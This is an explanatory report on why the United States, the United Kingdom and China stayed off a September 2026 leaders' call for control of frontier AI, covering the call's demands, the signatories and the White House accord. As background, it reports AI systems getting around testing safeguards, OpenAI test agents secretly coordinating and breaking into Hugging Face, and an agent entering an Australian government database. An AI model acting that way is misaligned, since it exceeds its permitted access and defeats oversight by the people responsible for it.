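# Why the United States, the United Kingdom and China did not sign the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI

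## What the call for control of frontier AI says and who signed it

"A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" is a joint political statement that 22 leaders published on 21 September 2026, at the start of the UN General Assembly's annual high-level week, when heads of state and government speak in New York. Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The leaders want companies to test these models before releasing them, governments to share standards and incident reports, and UN members to look into a new international institution. The signatories came from Europe, Africa, Asia, North America and Australia, but the United States, the United Kingdom and China did not sign.

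Those three absences matter more than most because few countries have frontier developers. On launch day Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, said that a few companies in a few countries are at the research front, according to *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), a report for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK. A developer's host state is the country where it is based and whose laws therefore bind it. The United States is the host state of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and China has frontier developers of its own. Britain matters partly because of its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

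### The text and its three demands

The statement is fewer than 250 words long, excluding the signatories' names. The President of the Republic of Finland posted the English version as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). In it, the leaders acknowledge that AI can improve lives and strengthen economies, but give two reasons for alarm: AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and "leading scientists and executives" warn that development could outpace the ability to manage its risks.

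The leaders name no incident, company or model, but a well-documented case of the kind they describe had become public a month earlier. According to a Reuters report of 26 August, summarised by the campaign website *Do not accept*, about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI test set up their own message board, although they were meant to have no contact with each other or with the internet. Some 700 of them then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and ran their own code on the company's machines.

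After the two alarms, the leaders state a principle: "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." They add that states and companies must develop and use AI in line with international law, and that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. "Must" is the firmest language they use, but they do not define control or make anyone responsible for securing it. They leave that responsibility to the three demands, which are weaker for larger bodies.

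**Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release; independent evaluation means that qualified people outside the company do the testing. The leaders also want evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks". An outsider who can only type questions into a finished product will miss a good deal. This is the most concrete of the demands, and "mandatory" is the strongest word in the document. But the leaders ask companies to include mandatory tests in their protocols, without asking governments to require those tests by law. A company could meet the literal demand by binding itself, and the leaders do not say what should follow if a model fails. Most of them probably had legislation in mind, but the wording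 leaves that open.

**Governments and regional organisations** should "further develop and coordinate common standards", report serious safety incidents to one another, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. "Further develop" implies that work is already under way. Signatories can do much of this among themselves without anyone else's permission, which is its chief attraction. Incident reporting is the weak point because the companies hold the information, and a government with no frontier developer on its territory has little of its own to share.

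Under the call, **UN members** should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution", which does not commit them to creating one. The leaders' outline of the institution is more ambitious. It would set standards and enable verification, which means checking that companies and states do what they have promised rather than trusting them to. It would also "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a defined level of AI ability that triggers an agreed response once a model reaches it. The proposal includes no timetable, budget or negotiating forum, and no power for the institution to license, inspect or forbid.

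The existing mechanisms are recent. A timeline on the UN site un.dk lists the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, both from 2024, as the mandate for a model of AI governance. It then lists an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which warned of catastrophic harm in June 2026 but, like the two agreements, is not an inspectorate.

Press summaries have made the third demand in particular sound stronger than it is. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes the leaders as seeking a "UN-backed body", although Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, would not say on launch day whether the work should happen inside the UN or regionally. A fact box from the Norwegian news agency NTB, printed by NRK, gives the institution the task of summoning states that cross the limits. In the English text, states meet for discussion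 when a model's ability crosses a threshold, so the Norwegian version makes a consultation sound like a proceeding against states. AFP's report in The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), describes the leaders as urging "binding" measures. That is a fair reading of "mandatory" if one assumes that laws will follow, but the call does not use the word "binding".

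The call is not binding. In *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026), Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, said it contains no treaty, no obligation and no possibility of sanctions, and called it a promise to want to make rules. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, said a signature from Støre does not steer what an American company explores or develops, though he allowed that such appeals may matter in the long run. Asked on the radio what an appeal changes, Micaelsen more or less conceded the point and said that governments have little choice but to use every diplomatic tool they have.

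The call imposed no legal duty on the governments that signed it, so legal obligation explains very little about why the United States, the United Kingdom and China did not sign. The political consequences of signing differed by country. Iceland could endorse mandatory testing without having to impose it on any frontier company at home, while an American president who signed would have faced questions about when he meant to impose it on OpenAI.

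### From a dinner in Rovaniemi to a launch in New York

The warnings the leaders cite had built up over the summer. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government for tools to slow AI development if necessary (Stan (2026), *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) linked the letter to models that had escaped their developers' control.

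In the second week of September, Evan Hubinger, a researcher and team leader at Anthropic, wrote on X that he thought it more than 10 percent likely that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had also publicly warned about the direction of the technology. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), an NTB story of 16 September, reports the reaction in Oslo. Støre said that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced. He said he was in close contact with colleagues abroad about a political response and expected to raise the matter at the UN the following week.

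According to Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026), the idea of a joint appeal had already come up about a week before the launch, at a dinner of European leaders in Rovaniemi, in northern Finland, where the official subject was the Arctic. Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, agreed there to front it. A week of hectic phone calls followed. On Sunday 20 September Støre was on his way to Canada to discuss the matter with Prime Minister Mark Carney, whose name was on the list the next day. Støre had also spoken to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who welcomed the plan. Guterres welcomed it again, publicly, after Stubb and Støre launched the call from UN headquarters, according to Emarat Al Youm's *ترحيب أممي بمبادرة ضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

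The text was cleared with twenty governments in only one week, and the haste probably explains some of its looseness. It may also explain why none of the three demands concerns the pace of development, although the July letter was about the means to slow AI down and Støre said at the launch that the most advanced models should develop only at a pace that lets people keep control. Stubb said that the world could compete, cooperate or slow development, and that he preferred cooperation. The call would surely have had fewer signatures if it had demanded a slowdown.

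Støre and Stubb launched the call together, so it is accurate to describe it as Norwegian and Finnish. Støre's name comes first, and the Finnish presidency presents the appeal as the work of both men. People often call it "Finland-led", which is an understandable mistake because the dinner took place in Finland, the Finnish presidency posted the English text, and Finland is the only country with two signatures. Norwegian journalists make the opposite mistake, as in the headline on Eriksen's article, which calls it Støre's appeal.

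### The launch list, and why the counts differ

| Region | Signatories on 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nordic countries | Jonas Gahr Støre (Norway), Alexander Stubb and Petteri Orpo (Finland), Mette Frederiksen (Denmark), Kristrún Frostadóttir (Iceland) |
| Rest of Europe | Friedrich Merz (Germany), Pedro Sánchez (Spain), Rob Jetten (Netherlands), Micheál Martin (Ireland), Kristen Michal (Estonia), Edgars Rinkēvičs (Latvia), Maia Sandu (Moldova) |
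| European Union | Ursula von der Leyen (President of the European Commission) |
| Türkiye, the Gulf and Central Asia | Hakan Fidan (Türkiye), Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani (Bahrain), Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan (United Arab Emirates), Kassym-Jomart Tokayev (Kazakhstan) |
| Africa | William Ruto (Kenya), Cyril Ramaphosa (South Africa) |
| Asia-Pacific | Lawrence Wong (Singapore), Anthony Albanese (Australia) |
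| North America | Mark Carney (Canada) |

The call has 22 signatories. Von der Leyen heads an EU institution, and the other 21 are national leaders and ministers. They come from 20 countries, because Finland's president, Stubb, and its prime minister, Orpo, both signed. Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers, and the other 17 countries signed through a head of state or government.

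News reports give different totals because they count different things. The President of the Republic of Finland's launch release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), correctly gives 22 leaders from 20 countries, if the Commission is counted as a leader without a country. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, wrote of 21 countries plus the Commission. She worked from the Dutch government's copy of 22 September, and her figure matches the number of signatures other than the Commission's, so it almost certainly counts Finland twice. A total of "22 countries" wrongly counts every signature, including the Commission's, as a separate country. AFP's "more than 20 countries" is too high by at least one, but Hindustan Times' "over 20 leaders" is correct. Eriksen's article gives 22 leaders in the body, but Støre and 22 others in the summary at the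 top. The leaders left the call open for endorsement, so a later total may differ without being wrong.

The leaders of only eight of the EU's 27 member states signed the call at launch, and von der Leyen's signature does not count for the others. None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council signed, which is awkward for a document that relies on the UN.

### The week of the launch

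AI was already a major subject at the Assembly when the leaders met. *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (Euronews, 2026) attributes this to the same incidents and insider warnings that the call cites.

- **Monday 21 September.** Støre and Stubb publish the call.
- **Tuesday 22 September.** In the General Assembly, Guterres asks for a multilateral framework for AI risk with independent oversight behind it. President Trump rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, in the words that China Daily carried in *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, sets out his wish for a global AI agreement under Britain's coming G20 presidency.
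- **Wednesday 23 September.** The Security Council meets on AI and international security. Altman and other developers urge it to establish international safety standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*.

Trump's general view was known before Tuesday's speeches. When the call was launched on Monday, NTB's reporter asked Støre what chance such an initiative had when leaders like Trump rejected the need for more regulation. Støre replied that one cannot begin by giving up. Tuesday's speeches may still have been partly a response to the call.

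### What a missing name can show

A reason for not signing is stated if the government itself gave it in public, and inferred if journalists, analysts or anyone else derived it from the government's other words and acts. For example, if a president condemns international control of AI without mentioning the list of signatories, it is a small inference that he stayed off the list for that reason, but it is still an inference. Where a government has said nothing about the call, every explanation is inferred, however obvious it looks.

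A name missing from a list shows only that the person had not signed when the list came out, not that they were asked or refused. The government may have received the text too late to approve it, or may have liked the substance but preferred another forum.

A country's absence from the launch list is weak evidence of its position on AI regulation. Sweden is missing, though it borders both of the countries that started the call. Brazil is missing too, but the day after the launch its president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the General Assembly that failing to regulate AI and the big technology companies would be an "unforgivable historical omission", and complained that those companies were bypassing the UN.

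There is little public evidence about who was invited. The best source is NTB's launch-day account, which describes telephone calls to countries in the "east, west, south and north" to gather as much support as possible during the high-level week. This suggests that many governments were approached, likely including at least London. Carney is the only leader the account names as having discussed the call for control before its release. It does not name the other guests at Rovaniemi or any government that turned down a request from Norway or Finland.

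Støre did not say that he had asked the United States or China to sign, and his remarks leave the question open. He acknowledged that progress depends heavily on both countries, and said that there was deep unease there too about AI's destructive potential. He also said that the G7, under French leadership, was working on its own ideas, and that an agreement there would include the United States. This could mean that Washington had already refused to sign. It is equally consistent with a decision not to ask, in a week when twenty other governments were easier to approach.

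## The United States: rejecting international control of AI

On 22 September 2026, the day after the call appeared, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any move towards a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. This is the closest thing to an American response to the call, but Trump was rejecting international control of AI in general and gave no reason for not signing the call itself. A week later, he and six companies signed a voluntary safety accord that overlaps with the call's first demand more than his speech would suggest.

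### What Trump told the General Assembly

AI was one of many subjects in Trump's 37-minute speech at the UN, along with Iran, Ukraine, the International Criminal Court and Venezuela, according to the Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). In the opening minutes, Roll Call's transcript shows, Trump said his administration had worked from its first day "to remove every single unnecessary regulation and obstacle" to doing business. He was talking about the whole economy, but he took a similar approach to AI.

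Trump said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua carried in the Global Times. He added that the United States would watch the technology closely and try to keep its lead safely and responsibly. He also renamed AI "super intelligence", the term American government documents would now use, according to *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026). An executive order of 29 September made the name official for federal agencies, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

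Trump argued by comparing warnings about AI with warnings about climate change. Borenstein (2026) quotes him in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, a report for the Associated Press (AP). Trump acknowledged that every major new technology brings challenges, but said the people who had said that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all".

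The comparison does not hold up well. Borenstein traces the 12 years to a 2018 UN report on the danger of exceeding 1.5 degrees Celsius of long-term warming, which did not forecast that everyone would be dead. The warnings that stirred Støre in September also came from different people, namely Amodei, Altman and Musk, who run American technology companies. The UN's scientific panel on AI had also just published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. Borenstein sums up its warning as a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm, which is a much less crude claim than the one Trump was answering.

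### Whether the speech was an answer to the call

In the remarks on AI that AP, Xinhua and AFP quoted, Trump mentions neither the call nor the two countries that launched it. AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports the speech alongside the call and notes that the United States and China are not signatories, but includes no American comment on the call itself. The quoted parts of the American speech in the Security Council the next day do not mention the call either. An official may have commented on it in a briefing that the agencies did not report. Unless such a comment turns up, the United States has no stated reason for not signing.

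The timing also counts against reading the speech as a reply, because Trump had his argument ready before the appeal was written. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026), from a partisan website, reports that on Monday 21 September Trump used the same line about people who said "We'll all be dead". The story was online shortly after half past twelve in New York. AFP's report links to a 14 September article about him rejecting new AI guardrails. At about that time, Støre and Stubb were just agreeing, over dinner in Rovaniemi, to front an appeal.

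Less than an hour before Trump spoke, Guterres had asked from the same podium for more oversight of AI and for "the responsible pacing" of its development. When Trump rejected a scheme to control "the artificial intelligence being spoken of so much", he could have meant the call, Guterres's request or the week's discussion of AI as a whole. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the general debate, up from five in the debate four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University.

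The signatories' third demand is that UN members explore an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states. That is surely a "globalist scheme" of the kind Trump rejected in his speech, so he probably would have refused to sign if Norway had asked him. But this inference rests on the third demand alone. He could reject a global scheme without objecting to outsiders testing a model before its release.

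### The same answer since September 2025

The United States held this position at least a year before the call. On 24 September 2025, the Security Council discussed AI and international peace and security at its 10,005th meeting (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025, machine-made transcript). Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Trump's science adviser, told the meeting that "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control and global governance of AI (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). Trump's 2026 sentence is close to a paraphrase of that statement.

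In 2025, Kratsios objected to global governance of AI because he thought the UN was the wrong venue and countries should keep control of their own AI policies, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The next day, the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes as a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss safety, gaps in capacity and how national rules fit together. The US government objected even when the UN was only starting a discussion forum, so it was unlikely to welcome an institution with standards and verification.

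In February 2026 Kratsios led the American delegation to an AI summit in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried, a year earlier in Paris, to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) summed up part of his message as rejecting global governance "for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty". It also offered allies "cutting-edge and sovereign AI technologies". So sovereignty had come to mean both freedom from international rules and having good AI, preferably from the United States.

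Kratsios returned to the Security Council on 23 September 2026, two days after the launch of the call. France had convened the meeting, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. He said worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new structure of global governance (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He told allies and partners that the United States wanted them to share in the benefits of AI. He accepted international dialogue, in the Council and elsewhere, but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted by the Center on International Cooperation).

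"Drift" is broader than the 2025 phrase "centralised control", which describes a body with powers. The institution in the call has none. But a drift toward global governance can also include studies, forums and appeals that might one day lead to a body with powers, and the call is an appeal to explore one. Kratsios's sentence therefore applies to the call without naming it.

### The American objections and the text of the call

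Sovereignty is the longest-standing objection. It has little legal basis here because the call binds nobody, but it is stronger against the call's reference to "verification". Verification would mean checking that companies keep their promises, and much of that checking would happen in the United States because so many frontier developers are American. A president who does not want foreign inspectors at OpenAI has good reason to object before any exploration of verification begins.

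Other governments cite sovereignty to argue against the American position. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the General Assembly that "we must build the capacity to audit these models", because the alternative was to depend on a handful of private companies, according to the same Xinhua report in the Global Times. For a country that relies on AI from American companies, an outside check on the models is part of sovereignty, and an American offer of better technology does not address that concern.

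The race with China is a more practical worry. AP's reporters connected Trump's rejection of control with his effort to win that race. China did not sign the call either, and restraint by the United States alone would put it at a disadvantage, although the leaders did not ask anyone to slow down and their demand for testing applies to companies in every country. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, unintentionally gave the Council an example of how restrictions can be a disadvantage. When OpenAI's agents broke into his company's systems, the company relied on a Chinese model in its defence because that model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). Limits on American models can send even American allies and customers to Chinese ones. But Delangue was talking about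 limits on what a model will do for its user, and testing a model before release need not add such limits.

The race is also a reason for verification. If Washington fears that Beijing would cheat on a promise to test, it needs a way to check, and the signatories want an institution that would provide one. China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China may be insincere, since it risks little by sounding cooperative while the Americans refuse. But the Trump administration was willing to discuss a notification mechanism for AI incidents with Beijing that same week, so it sees value in at least some arrangements with China.

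Trump's loudest objection was his distrust of UN bodies, but it applies only partly to the call. The leaders address UN members and want to build on existing mechanisms, but they do not say that the new institution must belong to the UN, and Støre would not say so either. According to Digital Watch's account of the 2025 debate, Washington preferred to work with like-minded nations. Few countries fit that description better than Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands, which all signed the call. If the US government had objected only to the venue, it could have proposed a different one.

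The final reason is the fear of slowing industry. Kratsios's comment about a "pause" is a reply to Guterres, who wanted responsible pacing, and to the AI company employees who wrote the July letter, but not to the call, which makes no demand about pace. Mandatory testing before release would delay companies somewhat, and a strict evaluator with full access might delay them considerably. Even so, the burden would be much smaller than Kratsios described, and the administration accepted one of the same kind a week later when it asked American companies to hire outside auditors.

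### The case for staying out, and the replies

Defenders of the American position have a stronger argument than the comparison with climate change. The United States would bear most of the compliance burden and commercial risk of international control. Most of the twenty signing countries have no frontier developer, so their leaders were asking for duties that would fall on other countries' companies. In an international institution, these countries could outvote the developers' home country on standards for an industry they do not have.

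Recent history also gives some support to Kratsios's worry about drift. The UN agreements of 2024 were followed by the Global Dialogue in 2025, the scientific panel's warning in June 2026 and, in September 2026, a call from twenty governments for an institution that would build on what already existed. None of these steps bound anyone, but each made the next seem natural. A government that does not want such steps to end in international control has reason to refuse early, when refusing has few consequences. It can also fairly say that refusing is more honest than signing a commitment it does not intend to keep.

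The United States, as host to the companies, can also act directly. The leaders who signed the call have to persuade companies abroad, while Trump could invite the companies to the White House, and eight days after the launch he had six signatures. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a supporter's commentary on the 2025 speech, states that there is no way the UN will dictate American AI policy.

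The best reply to the argument that each country should control its own AI policy is that American AI affects other countries. On the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in New York that an AI agent developed by OpenAI had got into an Australian government website in June. The Center on International Cooperation describes the target as a database of health statistics. Albanese had signed the call two days before he made the statement. If a model from one country can break into a government system in another, the second government has an interest in how the model was tested, but it has no way to act on that interest if each country controls only its own AI policy.

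Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Council that the risks of frontier AI are global and no country can contain them alone, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said the international community must now regulate AI. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the leaders of AI companies were right that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them", so governments could not ignore them.

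The companies are the most awkward critics for Trump because he wants to protect their industry. Amodei told the Council that "no company and no nation can manage this alone". He proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that let states evaluate frontier models and verify the results. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and fast, accurate incident reporting. He also said labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions by themselves.

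Much of this is close to the call's second demand, and Amodei's verification systems are close to its third. The critics make a strong case that governments must share standards and information across borders, but they mostly leave open in their speeches whether this requires a new international institution. States could also do it by treaty, through the G7, or in a club of countries with capable testers. Kratsios had no answer to the Australian case in the remarks that the agencies quoted, since better access to American technology does not help a government whose database an American model has already entered.

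### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Robles, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the unveiling. This preference is consistent with Trump's view that the United States needs no new rules specific to AI.

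At first the accord had no deadlines. A White House task force on AI formally adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December its leaders met the six companies and agreed deadlines for the "four central goals of its nonbinding accord" (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, quoting Semafor). The most detailed account, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026, on the website Paktechstan), names the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, as the task force's chairman. His role suggests that the administration sees frontier AI at least partly as a matter of national security.

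By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team that monitors the safety of its models and to have hired an external auditor to do the same. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and reviews by their boards are also due that month, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is a little odd because an auditor normally checks a company against a standard. One possible harmless explanation is that hiring takes time, and an auditor hired in December can start work in February. Still, a company could fully meet the first deadline before anyone has settled what its auditor is to measure.

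A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord, according to Faisal. The companies have only said that they will hire auditors, although Faisal writes that they "must", and The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) makes the dates sound like orders. The White House could still embarrass a company that failed, and a firm that sells to the federal government or needs its goodwill would hesitate to provoke it. Such pressure can be considerable, but it depends on the president wanting to apply it, and Trump has said publicly that he means to encourage the technology.

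### The accord and the call's first demand

The call makes its first demand of companies, and the accord is an agreement with companies, so the two are easy to compare.

| Point | The call's first demand | The White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Frontier developers in every country | Six American companies |
| Work inside the company | Transparent safety protocols | An internal safety team, minimum standards for controls, board reviews |
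| Testing before release | "Mandatory pre-deployment testing" | Monitoring of models, with deadlines by calendar date |
| Outside check | Independent evaluation with "sufficient access to assess risks" | An external auditor, which each company hires |
| Who sets the terms | Companies write the protocols; governments coordinate common standards under the second demand | The companies and the White House |
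| Legal force | None in itself; most signatories probably want laws to follow | None; the accord is voluntary |
| If a company fails | The leaders name no consequence | No penalty |

The accord and the call overlap considerably on outside checks. Both rest on the idea that a frontier developer should not be the only judge of its own models, and Trump signed the accord eight days after Støre and Stubb published the call. The accord is more detailed, with named companies and dated deadlines, while the call sets no timetable. If all six companies keep to the schedule, outsiders will be checking the work of the main American developers in early 2027, which is more than the call had achieved by then on its own.

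An auditor and an evaluator may do quite different jobs, however. An evaluator, as the call uses the word, tests whether a model can break into a network, help someone build a weapon, or evade its own safeguards. An auditor may do that too, but in business the word usually means someone who checks whether a company has followed its procedures. A company with excellent procedures can still release a dangerous model. Faisal describes the auditor as monitoring the safety of models, which suggests testing them, the more demanding job. The auditor's job will depend largely on what the minimum standards require and how much access the company gives to its systems. The leaders who signed the call at least explicitly demanded access.

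Timing is another difference. The signatories want models tested before release, when a bad result can still keep a model off the market. A company could meet the 31 December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, without delaying or testing any model. Because new frontier models come out every few weeks, a check after release will often concern a model the company has already replaced.

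Each company also picks and pays its auditor. Public companies have long done the same with their financial auditors, but the law holds those auditors to standards and punishes serious failures. No such law backs the accord. The call is no stricter on this point, since the leaders do not say who should choose or pay the evaluator. They do want governments to share standards and ensure that every region has access to trusted evaluation, which would make it harder for a company to find a lenient evaluator.

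The two documents differ less in legal force than the rhetoric of September suggested, since neither obliges a company to do anything. The governments disagree about the next step. Most of the leaders who wrote "mandatory" probably want testing that a company cannot skip, regardless of who is president or how close its competitors are. The Trump administration presents the voluntary arrangement as an alternative to regulation. Any of the six companies can leave it, and a later president can drop it. It does not cover other American developers, though a state law may.

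Trump could have agreed to the first demand without contradicting the accord, at least on a literal reading. The second would have been harder, although his own officials were discussing incident notification with China. He could not have agreed to the third without taking back what he told the General Assembly, and the leaders offered all three as a single text. The accord gives other governments no formal role, because its only parties are the president and the companies. Albanese, for example, would have to ask OpenAI or Washington for any findings by OpenAI's auditor on the agents that entered an Australian database.

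## The United Kingdom: absent from the call, seeking its own G20 agreement

On the evening of 22 September 2026, a few hours after Trump's speech, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked the same assembly for "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. The leaders who had published the call a day earlier also wanted common standards, and Burnham described their initiative as welcome, but he had not signed it. Unlike Trump's absence, Burnham's does not fit neatly with his views on international control, and most explanations of it are inferred.

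### Burnham's proposal at the UN

Burnham had taken office on 20 July, and this was his first speech to the General Assembly. He had told reporters its main promise on the eve of the Assembly, according to a Politico account relayed in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to broker a worldwide agreement on AI. Burnham said that warnings from people who know the technology had made him think again, though he did not want to become a "doom-monger".

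In the speech, Burnham said that elected governments must take the fundamental decisions about AI, and that global standards would give them the transparency and access they need to prepare. He argued that Britain could act as an "honest broker" in arranging these standards because it is America's closest ally, has deep ties with the EU, works with China, India and Brazil, and sits on the Security Council. The fullest account is Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, a report from the Press Association (PA).

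Burnham also announced "a new AI defence partnership with the United States" to protect critical national infrastructure, on the same evening that he asked for global rules of a kind Trump had just rejected. Stan (2026) noted in *'Rise to this moment'* that he gave no further detail about the partnership. PA's reporters wrote that the rules put Burnham on a "collision course" with the president, but the partnership suggests that he expected little conflict.

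### No stated reason has come to light

Before he spoke, Burnham was already under pressure to sign, as Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. One critic on his own side was Darren Jones, a cabinet minister under Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer. Jones called the signatories Britain's "natural allies" and saw no reason to stay away from them. He wanted Britain to sign and then offer to broker an agreement with the United States on how the call would apply.

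Burnham came closest to answering the call in one sentence of his UN speech. According to Hits Radio, he counted Norway's proposal among the "welcome initiatives from others" that his G20 plan would combine. This does not explain why the UK did not sign, because a government can endorse an appeal in September and build on it in a G20 agreement the following year.

Later government documents do little to explain the UK's absence. On 23 September Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, who had travelled to New York with Burnham, wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science. Narayan (2026) told him that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and did not mention the call. The Foreign Office did not mention it either on 28 September, when it answered a question from Lord Goldsmith about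 talks with other governments on regulating superintelligent AI (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That omission is weak evidence, because Goldsmith had asked his question ten days before the call was published. Downing Street's long news release on AI safety of 30 November also omits the call.

A spokesperson may have given reporters a reason that does not appear in any of these. Otherwise, Britain, like the United States, has stated no reason for not signing. The British government did explain its refusal to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

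### What may have kept Britain off the list

Burnham's G20 plan gives him an obvious motive for not signing. He has just told reporters that he will broker the global agreement on AI, so he gains little by becoming the twenty-third signatory to someone else's appeal. The signatories had also taken a position on whether the world needs a new international institution for AI, a question he might prefer to leave open until 2027. If he had endorsed that idea, other governments would have expected it in his first G20 draft, and Trump would have had a reason to reject the draft before reading it.

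But the call could have helped the G20 plan. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa signed it, as did Türkiye's foreign minister and the president of the European Commission. All five countries and the EU belong to the G20. Burnham could have gone into 2027 with these members already supporting a common text. Signatories also seem to have been free to pursue their own plans, since in the version posted by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders "welcome the recently launched initiatives" on the risks of frontier technologies.

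Burnham's wish to mediate between Washington, Brussels and Beijing may also have mattered. A mediator loses some credibility by signing a text that one party supports and another is sure to dislike. Von der Leyen had signed for the Commission, and Trump's dislike of international control was well known. By not signing, Burnham kept a formal distance from both.

Not signing did little to make the United Kingdom neutral, though. Burnham's request for global principles and standards was much closer to Støre's position than to Trump's. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the call even though both take care to stay on working terms with Washington and Beijing. Jones's suggestion also shows that a country could, in principle, both sign the call and broker an agreement. With Beijing, Burnham hurts his chances as a mediator more by introducing himself as America's closest ally than he would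 have by signing.

Closeness to the United States best explains the timing. Burnham was due to meet Trump on Tuesday 22 September, for the first time as prime minister, and according to Stanciuc he meant to assure Trump that Britain would take a measured approach to AI. Signing a demand for mandatory testing and a possible international institution on Monday would have made that conversation awkward. He also had the defence partnership to announce.

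Jones gave a more lasting reason. He said Britain's special access to American models through AISI is partly why the government will want to remain "in lock step with the United States". *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the AI safety report that Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published in November, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps. AISI tests the newest American models because the companies allow it to, and a hostile White House could make that harder. Most of the countries that signed the call have no comparable access to lose.

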